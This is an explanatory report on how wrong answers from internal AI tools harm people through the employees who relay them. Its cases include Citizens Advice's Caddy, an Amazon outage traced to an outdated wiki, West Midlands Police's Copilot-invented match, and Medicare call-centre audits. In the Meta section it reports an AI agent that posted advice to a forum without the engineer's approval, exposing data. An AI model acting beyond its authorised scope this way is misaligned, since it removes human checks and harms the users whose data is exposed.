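# Indirect harm from internal AI tools that employees act on

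## How an internal AI tool can harm someone who never uses it

Many organisations give their staff AI systems that search internal documents, answer questions about policy or help train new employees. The people those organisations serve do not use these systems and may not know they exist. A wrong answer can still harm them if an employee acts on it.

In a hypothetical case, a woman rings an advice charity to ask whether her savings rule her out of a benefit. The adviser is unsure and asks the charity's AI assistant, which searches the charity's guidance and returns the savings limit from a page written last year. The government has since raised the limit, and the woman would now qualify. But the adviser reads out the old figure, so she doesn't apply. The adviser thinks the call went well, and the benefits agency has no application on file. Because nobody refused her the benefit, she has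 no refusal letter and no decision to appeal.

An *internal tool* is an AI system that an organisation's staff use but the people it serves do not. The charity's assistant is a *retrieval assistant*, an internal tool that searches a set of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. A *training assistant* is an internal tool that teaches staff, answers trainees' questions or lets them practise. A training assistant's mistakes can surface after an employee has stopped using it, since the employee may repeat in June what it taught in January.

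The woman on the phone is the *affected person*, meaning the customer, patient, claimant or member of the public who is harmed. *Appendix A* of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, separates such people from a system's end users and notes that they "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". *Indirect harm* is harm to someone that results from an employee acting, or failing to act, on a tool's answer.

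This kind of harm fits the definition of an AI incident published in 2024 by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to any of the following harms", with no limit on how many steps may lie between the system and the harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the benefit that the woman never claimed would qualify. If a colleague had corrected the figure before the call ended, the event would have been a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard. They also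 allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which matters here because a single out-of-date page can mislead every adviser who asks about it.

The invented case resembles real projects. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) describes a project to help staff interpret the federal rules of the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), better known as food stamps. In Britain, advisers at some branches of Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice on problems such as benefits and debt, have put clients' questions to Caddy, a retrieval assistant.

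### The five links

Between the document and the affected person there are five links.

1. The *source document* is the policy, manual, wiki page or record from which the tool draws its answer. It may have been wrong from the start, or it may be a *stale document*, one that was once right and that events have overtaken.
2. The tool's answer can be wrong even when the document is right, because the tool may pick out the wrong passage or misstate the right one.
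3. The employee decides whether to act on the answer. Reading it out to a client is an act, and so is quietly dropping a line of inquiry because the answer makes it look pointless.
4. A later check is anything that could still catch the mistake, such as a supervisor's review or an audit of past calls. The charity in the invented case had none.
5. The effect on the affected person depends on that person's circumstances as well as on the error. The old savings limit makes no difference to a caller without savings, and it costs another caller a year of payments.

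Caddy involves the same chain of steps, but the check comes earlier. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and Citizens Advice's knowledge base, and drafts a reply with links. A supervisor then edits, approves or rejects the draft, and the adviser rewords the approved version to suit the client. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' guide, advisers see only supervisor-approved replies. If the supervisor rejects a reply, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead.

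*Caddy*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), reports that supervisors in an early trial judged 80% of the drafts good enough to pass on without revision, so their check found problems in one in five. But a supervisor who looks at the same outdated page as the tool will approve the same outdated answer. A check is most useful when the checker knows something that the source document does not contain.

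The check also takes time, and there is pressure to reduce it. Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. Stanford Law School describes two responses under consideration: letting experienced advisers approve their own answers, and creating a bank of vetted answers that staff could use without further review. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a question-and-answer page from the Scottish umbrella body for charities, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice calls the supervisor "a crucial safeguard" and in the same answer mentions plans to automate the responses that prove consistently correct. These plans seem reasonable, but rules change, and an answer that a supervisor vetted in spring can be out of date by autumn, so someone would have to keep rechecking the stored answers.

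### The difference from a public chatbot

A chatbot on a company's website can also give out an old or invented rule, but the customer sees the reply. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada, a customer bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot indicated that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The customer kept a screenshot of the reply, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

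The same customer had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and asked an employee about bereavement fares. The tribunal accepted the fare the customer remembered from that call, about $380 each way, because the airline offered no other figure. The tribunal had no evidence about whether the employee mentioned claiming the fare after the flight.

The person affected by an internal tool is in the position of a telephone caller who hears the tool's answer from an employee. The employee usually leaves out the link or caveat that appeared with the answer on the screen, and the caller has no reason to suspect that software was involved. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, presented this as an attraction of Caddy. *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Baker, 2025) quotes him telling Sky News that "people won't know when they're calling" that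 the person helping them is using AI. Citizens Advice has been open about Caddy and has published its code, but its stated transparency principle is that *advisers* know when they are using AI-generated information.

So the affected person can rarely supply the kind of evidence that decided the Air Canada case. If a record exists, the organisation holds it, in the tool's logs or a recording of the call, and someone there needs a reason to look for it.

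### Safeguard and relay

An adviser who uses an AI tool on a client's behalf can catch its mistakes. The adviser can notice that an answer does not fit the client's circumstances, ask a follow-up question, open the source document or remember that the rule has recently changed. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for studying caseworkers who use chatbots rather than clients who do, writing that trained staff "can prevent inaccurate or harmful answers from reaching downstream clients".

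In one study, researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a multiple-choice test on California's food-stamp rules, and showed some of them a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had wrong suggestions for 35 of the questions. On those questions, caseworkers who saw no suggestion chose the right answer 38% of the time, while those who saw the wrong suggestion did so 18.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Knowing the subject didn't protect them much. On questions that three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy to about 30%, although only four of the 35 questions were that easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

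An employee can therefore catch one of the tool's wrong answers and pass the next one on to a client. The employee may also make the mistake more convincing, because a client who would have doubted a chatbot has less reason to doubt a trained adviser at a reputable charity.

*Overreliance* is following a tool's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the terms this way and distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and an adviser who distrusts a tool may still have to use it. The distinction between overreliance and underreliance goes back to a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of "misuse" and "disuse". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance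 as typically unintentional, the result of expectations that do not match what the system can do.

Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. Suppose that in the invented case the assistant had returned the new savings limit, but the adviser had ignored it and quoted last year's figure from memory. The woman would still not have applied. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65% on the hardest questions, though they would have scored 100% if they had agreed with it every time.

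A count of a tool's errors cannot show whether the tool does harm, because staff also make mistakes without AI. The fair comparison is with the same staff doing the same work without the tool. Unaided caseworkers in the experiment averaged 49% on the whole test, which Gosciak and colleagues had deliberately made hard. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised that average by eight percentage points.

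Such an average can hide harm to some clients. As a rough example, suppose staff answer 100 questions like the 35 above, with a tool that is right on 80 of them. They would answer 38 correctly without the tool and about 62 with it. On the 80 questions the tool gets right, correct answers rise from about 30 to about 58, because a right suggestion lifts accuracy to 73%. On the other 20, correct answers fall from about eight to about four. These figures assume that the tool's mistakes fall evenly across easy and hard questions, which they may not. Far more clients gain than lose, and an organisation that looked only at the total would be right to be pleased. But about four clients get a wrong answer that they would not have got without the tool, and nobody in the office can tell which clients they are.

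Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help, so those without the tool answered from memory. Advisers at work have other resources. Before Caddy, according to Baker, they put callers on hold while they asked colleagues or searched the documentation by hand. The gain from correct suggestions would probably be smaller if the comparison were with staff who could consult a manual. The loss from wrong ones could be larger or smaller, since staff with the tool could also check the manual, if they thought to.

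### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study covers all five links.

Incident reports can trace a real mistake from document to harm. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, for example, covers the exposure of company and user data after an AI agent gave inaccurate advice inside Meta. But somebody has to notice an incident before it can be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that collect information from companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident, and a person harmed by a tool they never used may not know of it. The OECD's incident monitor draws on media reports, so the media must also cover an incident before it is included. A short list of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that cases are few, and no such list can show how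 often they occur.

Research on organisations, which predates these tools, deals with latent errors, which go unnoticed until some event turns them into harm, and correlated errors, which many staff make at once because they rely on the same source. This research is mainly useful here for separating what AI adds from what a bad manual would have done anyway.

Tests of the tools alone give the most reliable numbers, and they cover the first two links in the chain from tool to harm. On 12 October 2026, the best AI model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of guidance on food stamps, scored 76.93%, so wrong answers in this field are still common. Such tests measure only the tool's answers, before any employee has read them.

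Experiments on staff examine the third link. They randomly assign who sees a wrong answer, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the answer caused it. But the participants are often the wrong people, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The experiments also don't usually involve a client. Gosciak and colleagues measured caseworkers' accuracy but not outcomes such as whether people took up their food stamps, reasoning that too many other factors affect them.

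Pilots, inspections and staff surveys gather evidence from real workplaces, where employees deal with clients under time pressure. The usefulness of that evidence depends largely on what the organisation chooses to measure. According to DSIT, advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in the advice they gave, but an adviser can be confident and wrong, like the one who read out last year's savings limit. The measure closest to the affected person's experience is the *test call*, in which an auditor poses as a customer, asks a scripted question and checks the reply against the current rule. It tests the whole process that produces the answer the caller hears, although the auditor cannot tell from the reply whether it came from a tool, a manual or the employee's memory.

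## Reported incidents

Reports of indirect harm from internal tools are rare, and most leave out part of the chain of events. The fullest accounts concern Amazon, Meta and West Midlands Police, a British force. All three organisations have confirmed that an employee relied on a wrong answer from an AI tool. The police case is much easier for outsiders to check than the other two because it led to a parliamentary inquiry, an official inspection and a misconduct investigation, which together made most of the dates public. Amazon and Meta have released only a few sentences each.

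### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping website failed several times within a week. One outage began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time on 5 March and lasted about six hours. Insurance Journal (2026) gives a peak of about 22,000 user reports on Downdetector, an outage-tracking website, and quotes Amazon's explanation that the problem was "related to a software code deployment".

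The following week, in a statement disputing press coverage of the failures, Amazon disclosed that in one of them an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

The statement briefly mentions each step that led to the harm. The source document was outdated. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the tool added something of its own and that the wiki did not explicitly contain the bad advice. The engineer then acted on the advice. A later safeguard also failed, since Amazon writes that its systems allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. The affected people were presumably shoppers who couldn't use part of the website or app for a while. The statement leaves out what the advice was, what the engineer did with it, how long the problem lasted and how many shoppers noticed.

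Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes a six-hour outage that locked Amazon shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. The headline attributes the crash to advice from an old wiki, but the article gives no evidence that the engineer who followed that advice caused this outage. Amazon calls the week's failures "separate, unrelated operational issues" that varied in impact and duration. An engineer acting on bad advice could have deployed the faulty code on 5 March, but neither Amazon nor Roytburg establishes a connection.

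Amazon and the press also disagree about how far AI contributed to the wider run of failures. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Nolan (2026) writes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that CNBC also reported the deletion. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

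These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The deleted line described a trend since the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's statement covers a single week. "AI-assisted change" is also a broader category than AI-written code. An engineer who makes a change by hand because an AI tool recommended it has used AI assistance without deploying any AI-written code, so the wiki incident could fit the deleted phrase and Amazon's denial could still be literally true. The published reports don't establish whether someone deleted the line because it was an early guess that the evidence didn't support or because it was an embarrassing finding.

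Amazon writes that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" and calls it a user error that spread too far. Amazon has a point, since an engineer who read the same outdated page without AI might have made the same mistake, and a well-designed system should contain such a mistake whatever its source. But the page may have carried an old date or a link to a newer version, which an engineer reading only the tool's answer could easily miss. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much the tool contributed to the mistake without seeing the page and the answer.

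The remedy is also disputed. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance but denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

### Meta: an answer posted without approval

In the Meta case, also from March 2026, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent, which could take actions as well as write text, posted its answer directly to the forum, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

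The Information first reported the security incident at Meta, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and quotes Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton.

Neither account identifies a source document, so the agent may have misread a good one, relied on a bad one or made the advice up. The engineer who had called on the agent was the obvious person to check its answer, but the agent posted it without approval before the engineer could do so. With Caddy, a supervisor has to approve the answer first.

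The agent's post carried a disclaimer saying that the answer came from AI. According to Clayton, a reply in the thread from the employee dealing with the agent showed that they knew it was a bot. It is not very surprising that the disclaimer did not prevent the mistake, because the agent's correct answers carry the same one, and an employee who has found earlier answers useful has little reason to question this one.

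It is less clear whether anyone was harmed. The possible victims are Meta's users, who had no part in the exchange and no way of knowing about it. Clayton says that "no user data was mishandled", which could mean that nobody opened the data or that nobody misused what they saw. If the exposure alone violated users' rights, the event was an incident under the OECD definition in the previous section. If it didn't, and no other harm followed, the event was closer to a near miss.

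Clayton also put the responsibility on the employee, telling The Verge that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton pointed out that the agent took no technical action itself beyond posting bad advice, as a human could have. The Verge replies that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it. Both points seem right to me, but they leave out the agent's failure to wait for approval, which was a fault in the tool regardless of the quality of its advice.

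### West Midlands Police: a match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, and no Maccabi fans were allowed in. The city council's safety advisory group had recommended giving them no tickets, as West Midlands Police preferred. A police report to the group cited a match in Britain between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

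Craig Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, gave MPs the history of the search in a letter. Andy Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported on the wider episode as chief inspector of constabulary, and a committee of MPs did so in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Together they give this order of events:

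- 5 September 2025: the force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in Britain. The result goes by email to the silver commander, who is responsible for the tactical plan.
- 17 September: the intelligence manager passes the result on at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy.
- 1 October: an officer speaks to Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.
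- 7 October: the silver commander briefs the advisory group orally.
- 10 October: the gold commander writes to the group's chair, who has asked for a clearer rationale.
- 16 October: after another oral briefing, the group decides that Maccabi fans should get no tickets.
- 24 October: the group meets again to reconsider, with a written police report that includes the invented match.

The invented match first appeared in the written evidence eight days after the decision. Cooke reviewed recordings of the two earlier meetings and found that the briefing on 16 October did not contain the errors that later appeared in the report. The evidence therefore does not show that the Copilot error caused the ban. The force had other grounds for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match.

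The force had the false information well before the decision. Cooke writes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they settled on their recommendation, and Guildford's dates support this, at least for the invented match. It is hard to say what difference that match made. The report's sentence about the match mentions no trouble, so on its own it gave no reason to keep anyone out.

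Citing confidential evidence, the Home Affairs Committee reports that some of the key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that AI-sourced information reached the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the decision. The force's assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban, so errors on that subject could have mattered far more than the invented match. The committee does not say exactly which claims came from Copilot, and Cooke's letter attributes only the invented match to it. AI may have contributed to the original decision, but the public evidence does not show how much.

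The report of 24 October mattered even though the ban was already in place, because the group was supposed to be reconsidering it. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and asked the police for information robust enough to rely on. An accurate report would have given the group a fair chance to change its mind, but the ban stayed in place. One officer told the inspectors that the force also drew its main media messages from the report, so the report's errors reached the public too. The IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police conduct, describes the allegation that the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". Given the dates, it could have underpinned only the decision to keep the ban.

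Cooke attributes the force's errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The other seven of the eight inaccuracies he lists in the force's report concern Amsterdam, and they generally make the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more to blame. The report said that fans threw members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed. The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and recalled mentioning 5,000 about a different match, in Paris.

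That last mistake, a specific and plausible figure with no basis, looks like an AI hallucination, but it may have come from a misunderstood conversation. The force also had official Dutch reports that contradicted some of its claims. Staff who do not check a colleague's notes against reports they already have are unlikely to check Copilot's output either. Confirmation bias is a better explanation for the Amsterdam claims than for the West Ham match, which did not make the fans look any worse. The simpler explanation for the match is that nobody looked it up. Over seven weeks, the claim passed from an email to a plan, a briefing and then a report, although anyone could have checked it against a list of past fixtures in a few minutes.

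The force's dedicated intelligence structure might have caught the error, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through that structure, and that the officer commanding intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report. The advisory group might also have caught it, but the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group did not challenge the police evidence enough.

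The people affected were the Maccabi fans who could not attend and, less directly, Jewish residents of Birmingham, whose trust in the police suffered. The committee blames much of that loss of trust on the force's failure to consult those residents before the decision. It is impossible to tell how much of the harm to either group came from Copilot. The AI error most clearly damaged the force's own credibility. Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January, Guildford told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI, but learned three days later that it did. The committee found that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, but that others in the force already knew about Copilot by the second hearing.

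The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. If so, testing before deployment would not have caught the problem, because the force had never decided to deploy the tool for this work. After Guildford retired, the acting chief constable paused the use of Copilot across the force, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. The IOPC announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. In September, Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reported that inspectors wanted chief constables to put robust quality checks on any intelligence product made with AI.

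### Smaller and borderline cases

Other cases are less complete, or stretch the definition of an internal tool.

In Australia, a Commonwealth Bank employee reportedly passed on a wrong phone number from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a public chatbot, but an employee who uses it to answer someone else's question relays its answer just as an adviser relays Caddy's. A wrong number may waste only a minute of the caller's time, and the press probably never reports most mistakes this small.

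According to two anonymous officials, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort recruits' résumés, and the tool wrongly sent some recruits to a shorter training course. This is a borderline case because the tool sorted people instead of advising staff, but the path to harm is similar. An officer who missed part of the training might later mistreat or endanger a member of the public. There is no public evidence that this happened, and such evidence would be hard to find, since an investigator looking into an officer's mistake would have to think to ask how the agency chose that officer's course.

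In the gravest case, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system that US forces were using, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Even if outdated intelligence led to the strike, that alone would not show that the tool made a difference, because planners working without AI could have used the same intelligence.

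### What case reports leave out

None of these reports includes the total number of uses, so the risk per use can't be calculated from them. Nobody has published how many answers Amazon's engineers or West Midlands officers took from AI tools in the same period, or how many were right. The same handful of cases could come from thousands of uses or from hundreds of millions. The reports also omit the mistakes that staff avoided because a tool gave them the right answer.

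Known cases are not typical, because somebody has to trace the harm back to the tool before a case comes to light. At Amazon and Meta, a computer system failed, which gave engineers an immediate reason to look for the cause. Even then, the public learned about the Meta incident from a leak, and Amazon described the wiki incident while responding to press reports based on internal documents. In Birmingham, the football match had become a national controversy. Cooke's team received about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, and four months after the search, one interviewee contradicted the chief constable and named Copilot.

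Few wrong answers are investigated this thoroughly. When an advice charity gives a caller the wrong savings limit, nothing alerts anyone to the error and no inspector looks into it. Findings about untraceable AI text at the US Department of Veterans Affairs suggest that some organisations might be unable to trace such a mistake even if they tried. Reported cases therefore probably overrepresent sudden, visible failures at large organisations and underrepresent small losses spread across many clients.

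Incident databases inherit these gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry for the Meta case, *Incident 1471* (2026), rests on a single press report from The Verge, which credits The Information with the original story. The OECD's monitor also has an entry on the event. Because both entries describe one incident, with one main line of evidence, a count across the two databases should include it only once.

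The entry is still useful because it is public, links to its source and marks the claims as allegations. It also names Meta's users among those harmed, which Meta does not concede. But it lists only the company, the AI system and the alleged victims as parties, and mentions the employee who followed the advice only in the written description. A researcher looking for harm caused by employees acting on AI advice would probably have to read the descriptions one by one. The software that suggests similar incidents compares their wording, and for this entry it suggests incidents involving self-driving Uber cars and crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

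The database accepts an incident without an outside report only if it is a "variant", meaning that it has the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. A second Meta employee's account of the same agent could qualify, but the first known mistake by a charity's assistant would still need outside coverage.

The organisations that supply the facts have an interest in how people interpret them. Amazon sells AI services and, according to Roytburg, has pushed its own engineers to adopt AI tools, so "user error" is a convenient finding for it. Meta's spokesperson, as quoted by The Verge, also blamed the user. An organisation that bought its tool from someone else may instead have an incentive to blame the tool. The police interviewee called the West Ham match "an AI hallucination", which is accurate about where the claim began but leaves out that officers had seven weeks in which they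 could have checked it.

Whom an organization blames affects what it fixes. A company that blames the engineer will write new guidance or offer training, and may leave the outdated page where the tool can retrieve it. A police force that blames Copilot can switch it off and still accept unchecked claims from other sources. Finding out whether the engineer was unusually careless would require showing the same advice to several comparable engineers and counting how many followed it.

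## How organisations pass errors on, with and without AI

Organisations gave people wrong answers long before they had AI tools, often because staff relied on a manual or computer system that was wrong. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how such errors persist in organisations, and auditors have measured how often call-centre staff pass them on.

### Theories of hidden error

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that trouble had built up for years before anyone recognised it. During this "incubation period", people overlooked or misunderstood events that contradicted their beliefs about the hazard. Outsiders sometimes complained, but the organisations disregarded them.

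*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on this work, quotes Turner's description, from a 1978 book, of how a small disturbance near an organisation's centre can produce a "large-scale, but orderly error". The hierarchy amplifies the mistake because it distributes wrong instructions by the same route as right ones. By this reasoning, a well-run organisation would spread a wrong answer in a shared source further than a badly run one, because its staff follow the guidance. Clients might also notice the error before staff do, and staff might not believe them.

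*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures from latent ones. Active failures are mistakes by front-line staff, such as pilots or control-room operators, and have an immediate effect. Latent failures are earlier decisions whose consequences appear only when something local triggers them. Organisations put layers of defence between a mistake and its consequences, and an accident happens when the weaknesses in all the layers coincide. In the advice charity's case, the old savings limit on the page is the latent failure and reading it out is the active failure.

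Reason argues that an isolated mistake is very unlikely to cause damage in a highly protected system, and that simpler systems have fewer defences, so it takes fewer latent failures to produce an accident. On a telephone advice line, the adviser is often the only defence between the page and the caller, so an error that a nuclear plant would contain can reach the caller.

Figures from the nuclear industry suggest that bad written instructions are a major cause of error, and a much more common one than failure to follow instructions. An industry analysis of 180 reported events, which Reason cites, identified 387 root causes and classed 52% of them as human performance problems. Deficient procedures or documentation accounted for 43% of those problems, and failure to follow procedures for 16%.

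A weakness of these theories is that almost any disaster looks as if it had been incubating once an inquiry has gone through the files. Reason concedes that the idea of latent failures would be of little use if people could recognise them only afterwards. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, objects that accident investigators study only systems that failed, not those with the same characteristics that didn't. For example, plenty of organisations have outdated pages that have never hurt anyone, so no accident investigator examines them.

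One way around the problem is to count errors before they do harm. Ramanujam (2003) did this in *The effects of discontinuous change on latent errors in organizations*, using internal audit data from a financial institution and defining latent errors as departures from procedure or policy that could have consequences. Discontinuous change increased these errors, and the size of the increase depended on how risky the work was. If the same holds for advice work, a shared source is most dangerous just after a reform or merger, when staff are also most likely to need to look things up.

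Carroll, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Organizational Errors*, argue that some errors belong to the organisation and are worth studying separately from individual errors. They define organisational errors as actions by several participants that depart from the organisation's rules and could lead to harm. On this view, when forty advisers repeat the same wrong figure, the error needs a single explanation, and retraining them one at a time would not address the shared cause.

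But a stale document fits both definitions badly. An adviser who reads the official page to a caller has not departed from any rule. If anyone did, it was whoever should have updated the page, and in many offices no rule gives anyone that job. Understanding Society's *Errors in organizations* (2016), a blog essay, better describes this kind of error as a practice that used to be correct but becomes a serious mistake because circumstances have changed. Its example is a university admissions office that keeps mailing glossy brochures to teenagers who now look only at Facebook.

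### Medicare's call centres

The best measurements of wrong answers from before AI come from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, phoned Medicare's call centres and asked questions whose answers it already knew. This test did not depend on a disaster having happened, so Perrow's objection does not apply.

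The first audit, GAO's *Medicare* (2002), followed complaints from doctors that call-centre staff often gave them wrong information about billing. The auditors made 61 calls to five centres, introducing themselves as auditors and asking staff to answer as if speaking to a doctor. They took their three questions from the "frequently asked questions" pages of the call-centre operators' own websites. Staff still gave complete and accurate answers only 15% of the time.

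GAO's *Medicare* (2004), published that July, reported a larger audit of the same kind of centre. The auditors asked each of four billing questions 75 times across 34 centres, and experts at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the scoring. A separate report that December, also titled *Medicare* (2004), covered the national help line for patients and their families. This time the auditors invented callers with names and postcodes and asked each of six questions 70 times.

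| Audit | Usual callers | Calls | Correct and complete | Partly correct or incomplete | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, February 2002 | Doctors | 61 | 15% | 53% | 32% | 2 calls, excluded from the percentages |
| GAO, July 2004 | Doctors and other providers | 300 | 4% | 42% | 54% | None |
| GAO, December 2004 | Patients and families | 420 | 61% | Counted as wrong | 29% | 10% |

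CMS objected that an incomplete answer is not a wrong one. GAO replied that four of the six questions on the patient line had one-part answers, so a response could not be incomplete. For the other two, it argued that a partial answer would mislead callers. A caller who learns that Medicare pays for a power wheelchair, but not that the patient must pay at least $1,000, has reason to feel misinformed.

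The patient line did far better than the provider lines, and only the patient line gave staff written scripts for the questions. That suggests scripts help, though the billing questions were probably harder.

#### Why staff with manuals still erred

Staff on the provider lines used websites, bulletins, memorandums and a paper manual, and CMS estimated that it made about 200 policy changes a year. For one question, about billing for work done by therapy students, staff referred the auditors to 13 sources. Twelve were wrong or incomplete. The thirteenth contained the auditors' exact question, but part of the answer was elsewhere in the document. GAO points out that an employee could have read that entry and given the wrong answer, believing it to be correct and complete. A retrieval assistant that picked out the best-matching passage could make the same mistake.

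In 2002 GAO also checked whether ten contractors had told doctors about four rule changes in time. In 11 of the 40 cases, the change appeared in the bulletins GAO reviewed only after it was due to take effect, or did not appear at all.

The patient line worked much like a retrieval assistant, with an operator between the caller and the scripts. The operator typed in keywords, chose from a list of scripts and read out all or part of one. When a single script clearly contained the answer, as it did for a question about supplementary insurance, 81% of calls got the right answer. A question about a $600 credit for prescription drugs went wrong in 55 of 70 calls. The general script on the credit referred operators to a second script, which listed the kinds of income that didn't count. Most operators seem never to have opened the second script, so they added up all the income and gave the wrong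 answer.

That one question accounted for 55 of the audit's 122 wrong answers. Staff got it wrong in 79% of calls, compared with 19% for the other five questions together. Different operators working from the same script went wrong in the same way.

Other mistakes came from individual operators. One operator read that a patient needed adequate "trunk strength" to qualify for a power wheelchair and explained that the patient's car must have enough space in the trunk. The source was right, so a better search tool would not have helped. An AI tool could have helped with the $600 credit, since it can combine two documents that a hurried operator would not open. But it could also introduce an error by combining a current document with an outdated one.

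#### Why monitoring missed the problem

On Medicare's patient line, the contractors' supervisors evaluated four calls a month for each operator, about the industry norm, and a subcontractor checked more calls. In April 2004 the subcontractor put overall accuracy at about 94%. That month, consultants made 49 calls about the new drug card and drug benefit and found that staff answered between 39% and 69% of the questions accurately.

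Part of the gap came from lenient marking, since a call could pass if the operator said something correct without fully answering the question. The rest probably arose because the subcontractor averaged over every topic callers raised, including the easy ones, while the consultants looked at one difficult subject. GAO recommended tracking accuracy by question as well as by operator, and CMS agreed.

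The dispute returned two years later, when GAO audited the same line again. According to California Healthline's *Drug Benefit Help Line Offers Inadequate Answers*, GAO made 500 calls and received inadequate or incorrect answers about a third of the time. The White House (2006) replied that Medicare's own monitoring, based on a random sample of real calls, showed 93% accuracy since January. Both figures could be right, because the auditors asked only five questions. The White House also cited caller satisfaction of 84% to 85% as a sign of accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because a caller given a confident wrong answer has no reason to be dissatisfied.

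GAO warns that its results for the patient line apply only to the calls it made. The callers in these audits were auditors, so nobody lost money or treatment, and the figures measure wrong answers rather than harm.

### A faulty heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. British GPs use the score to help decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. It is an internal tool, though not the kind of AI that writes answers.

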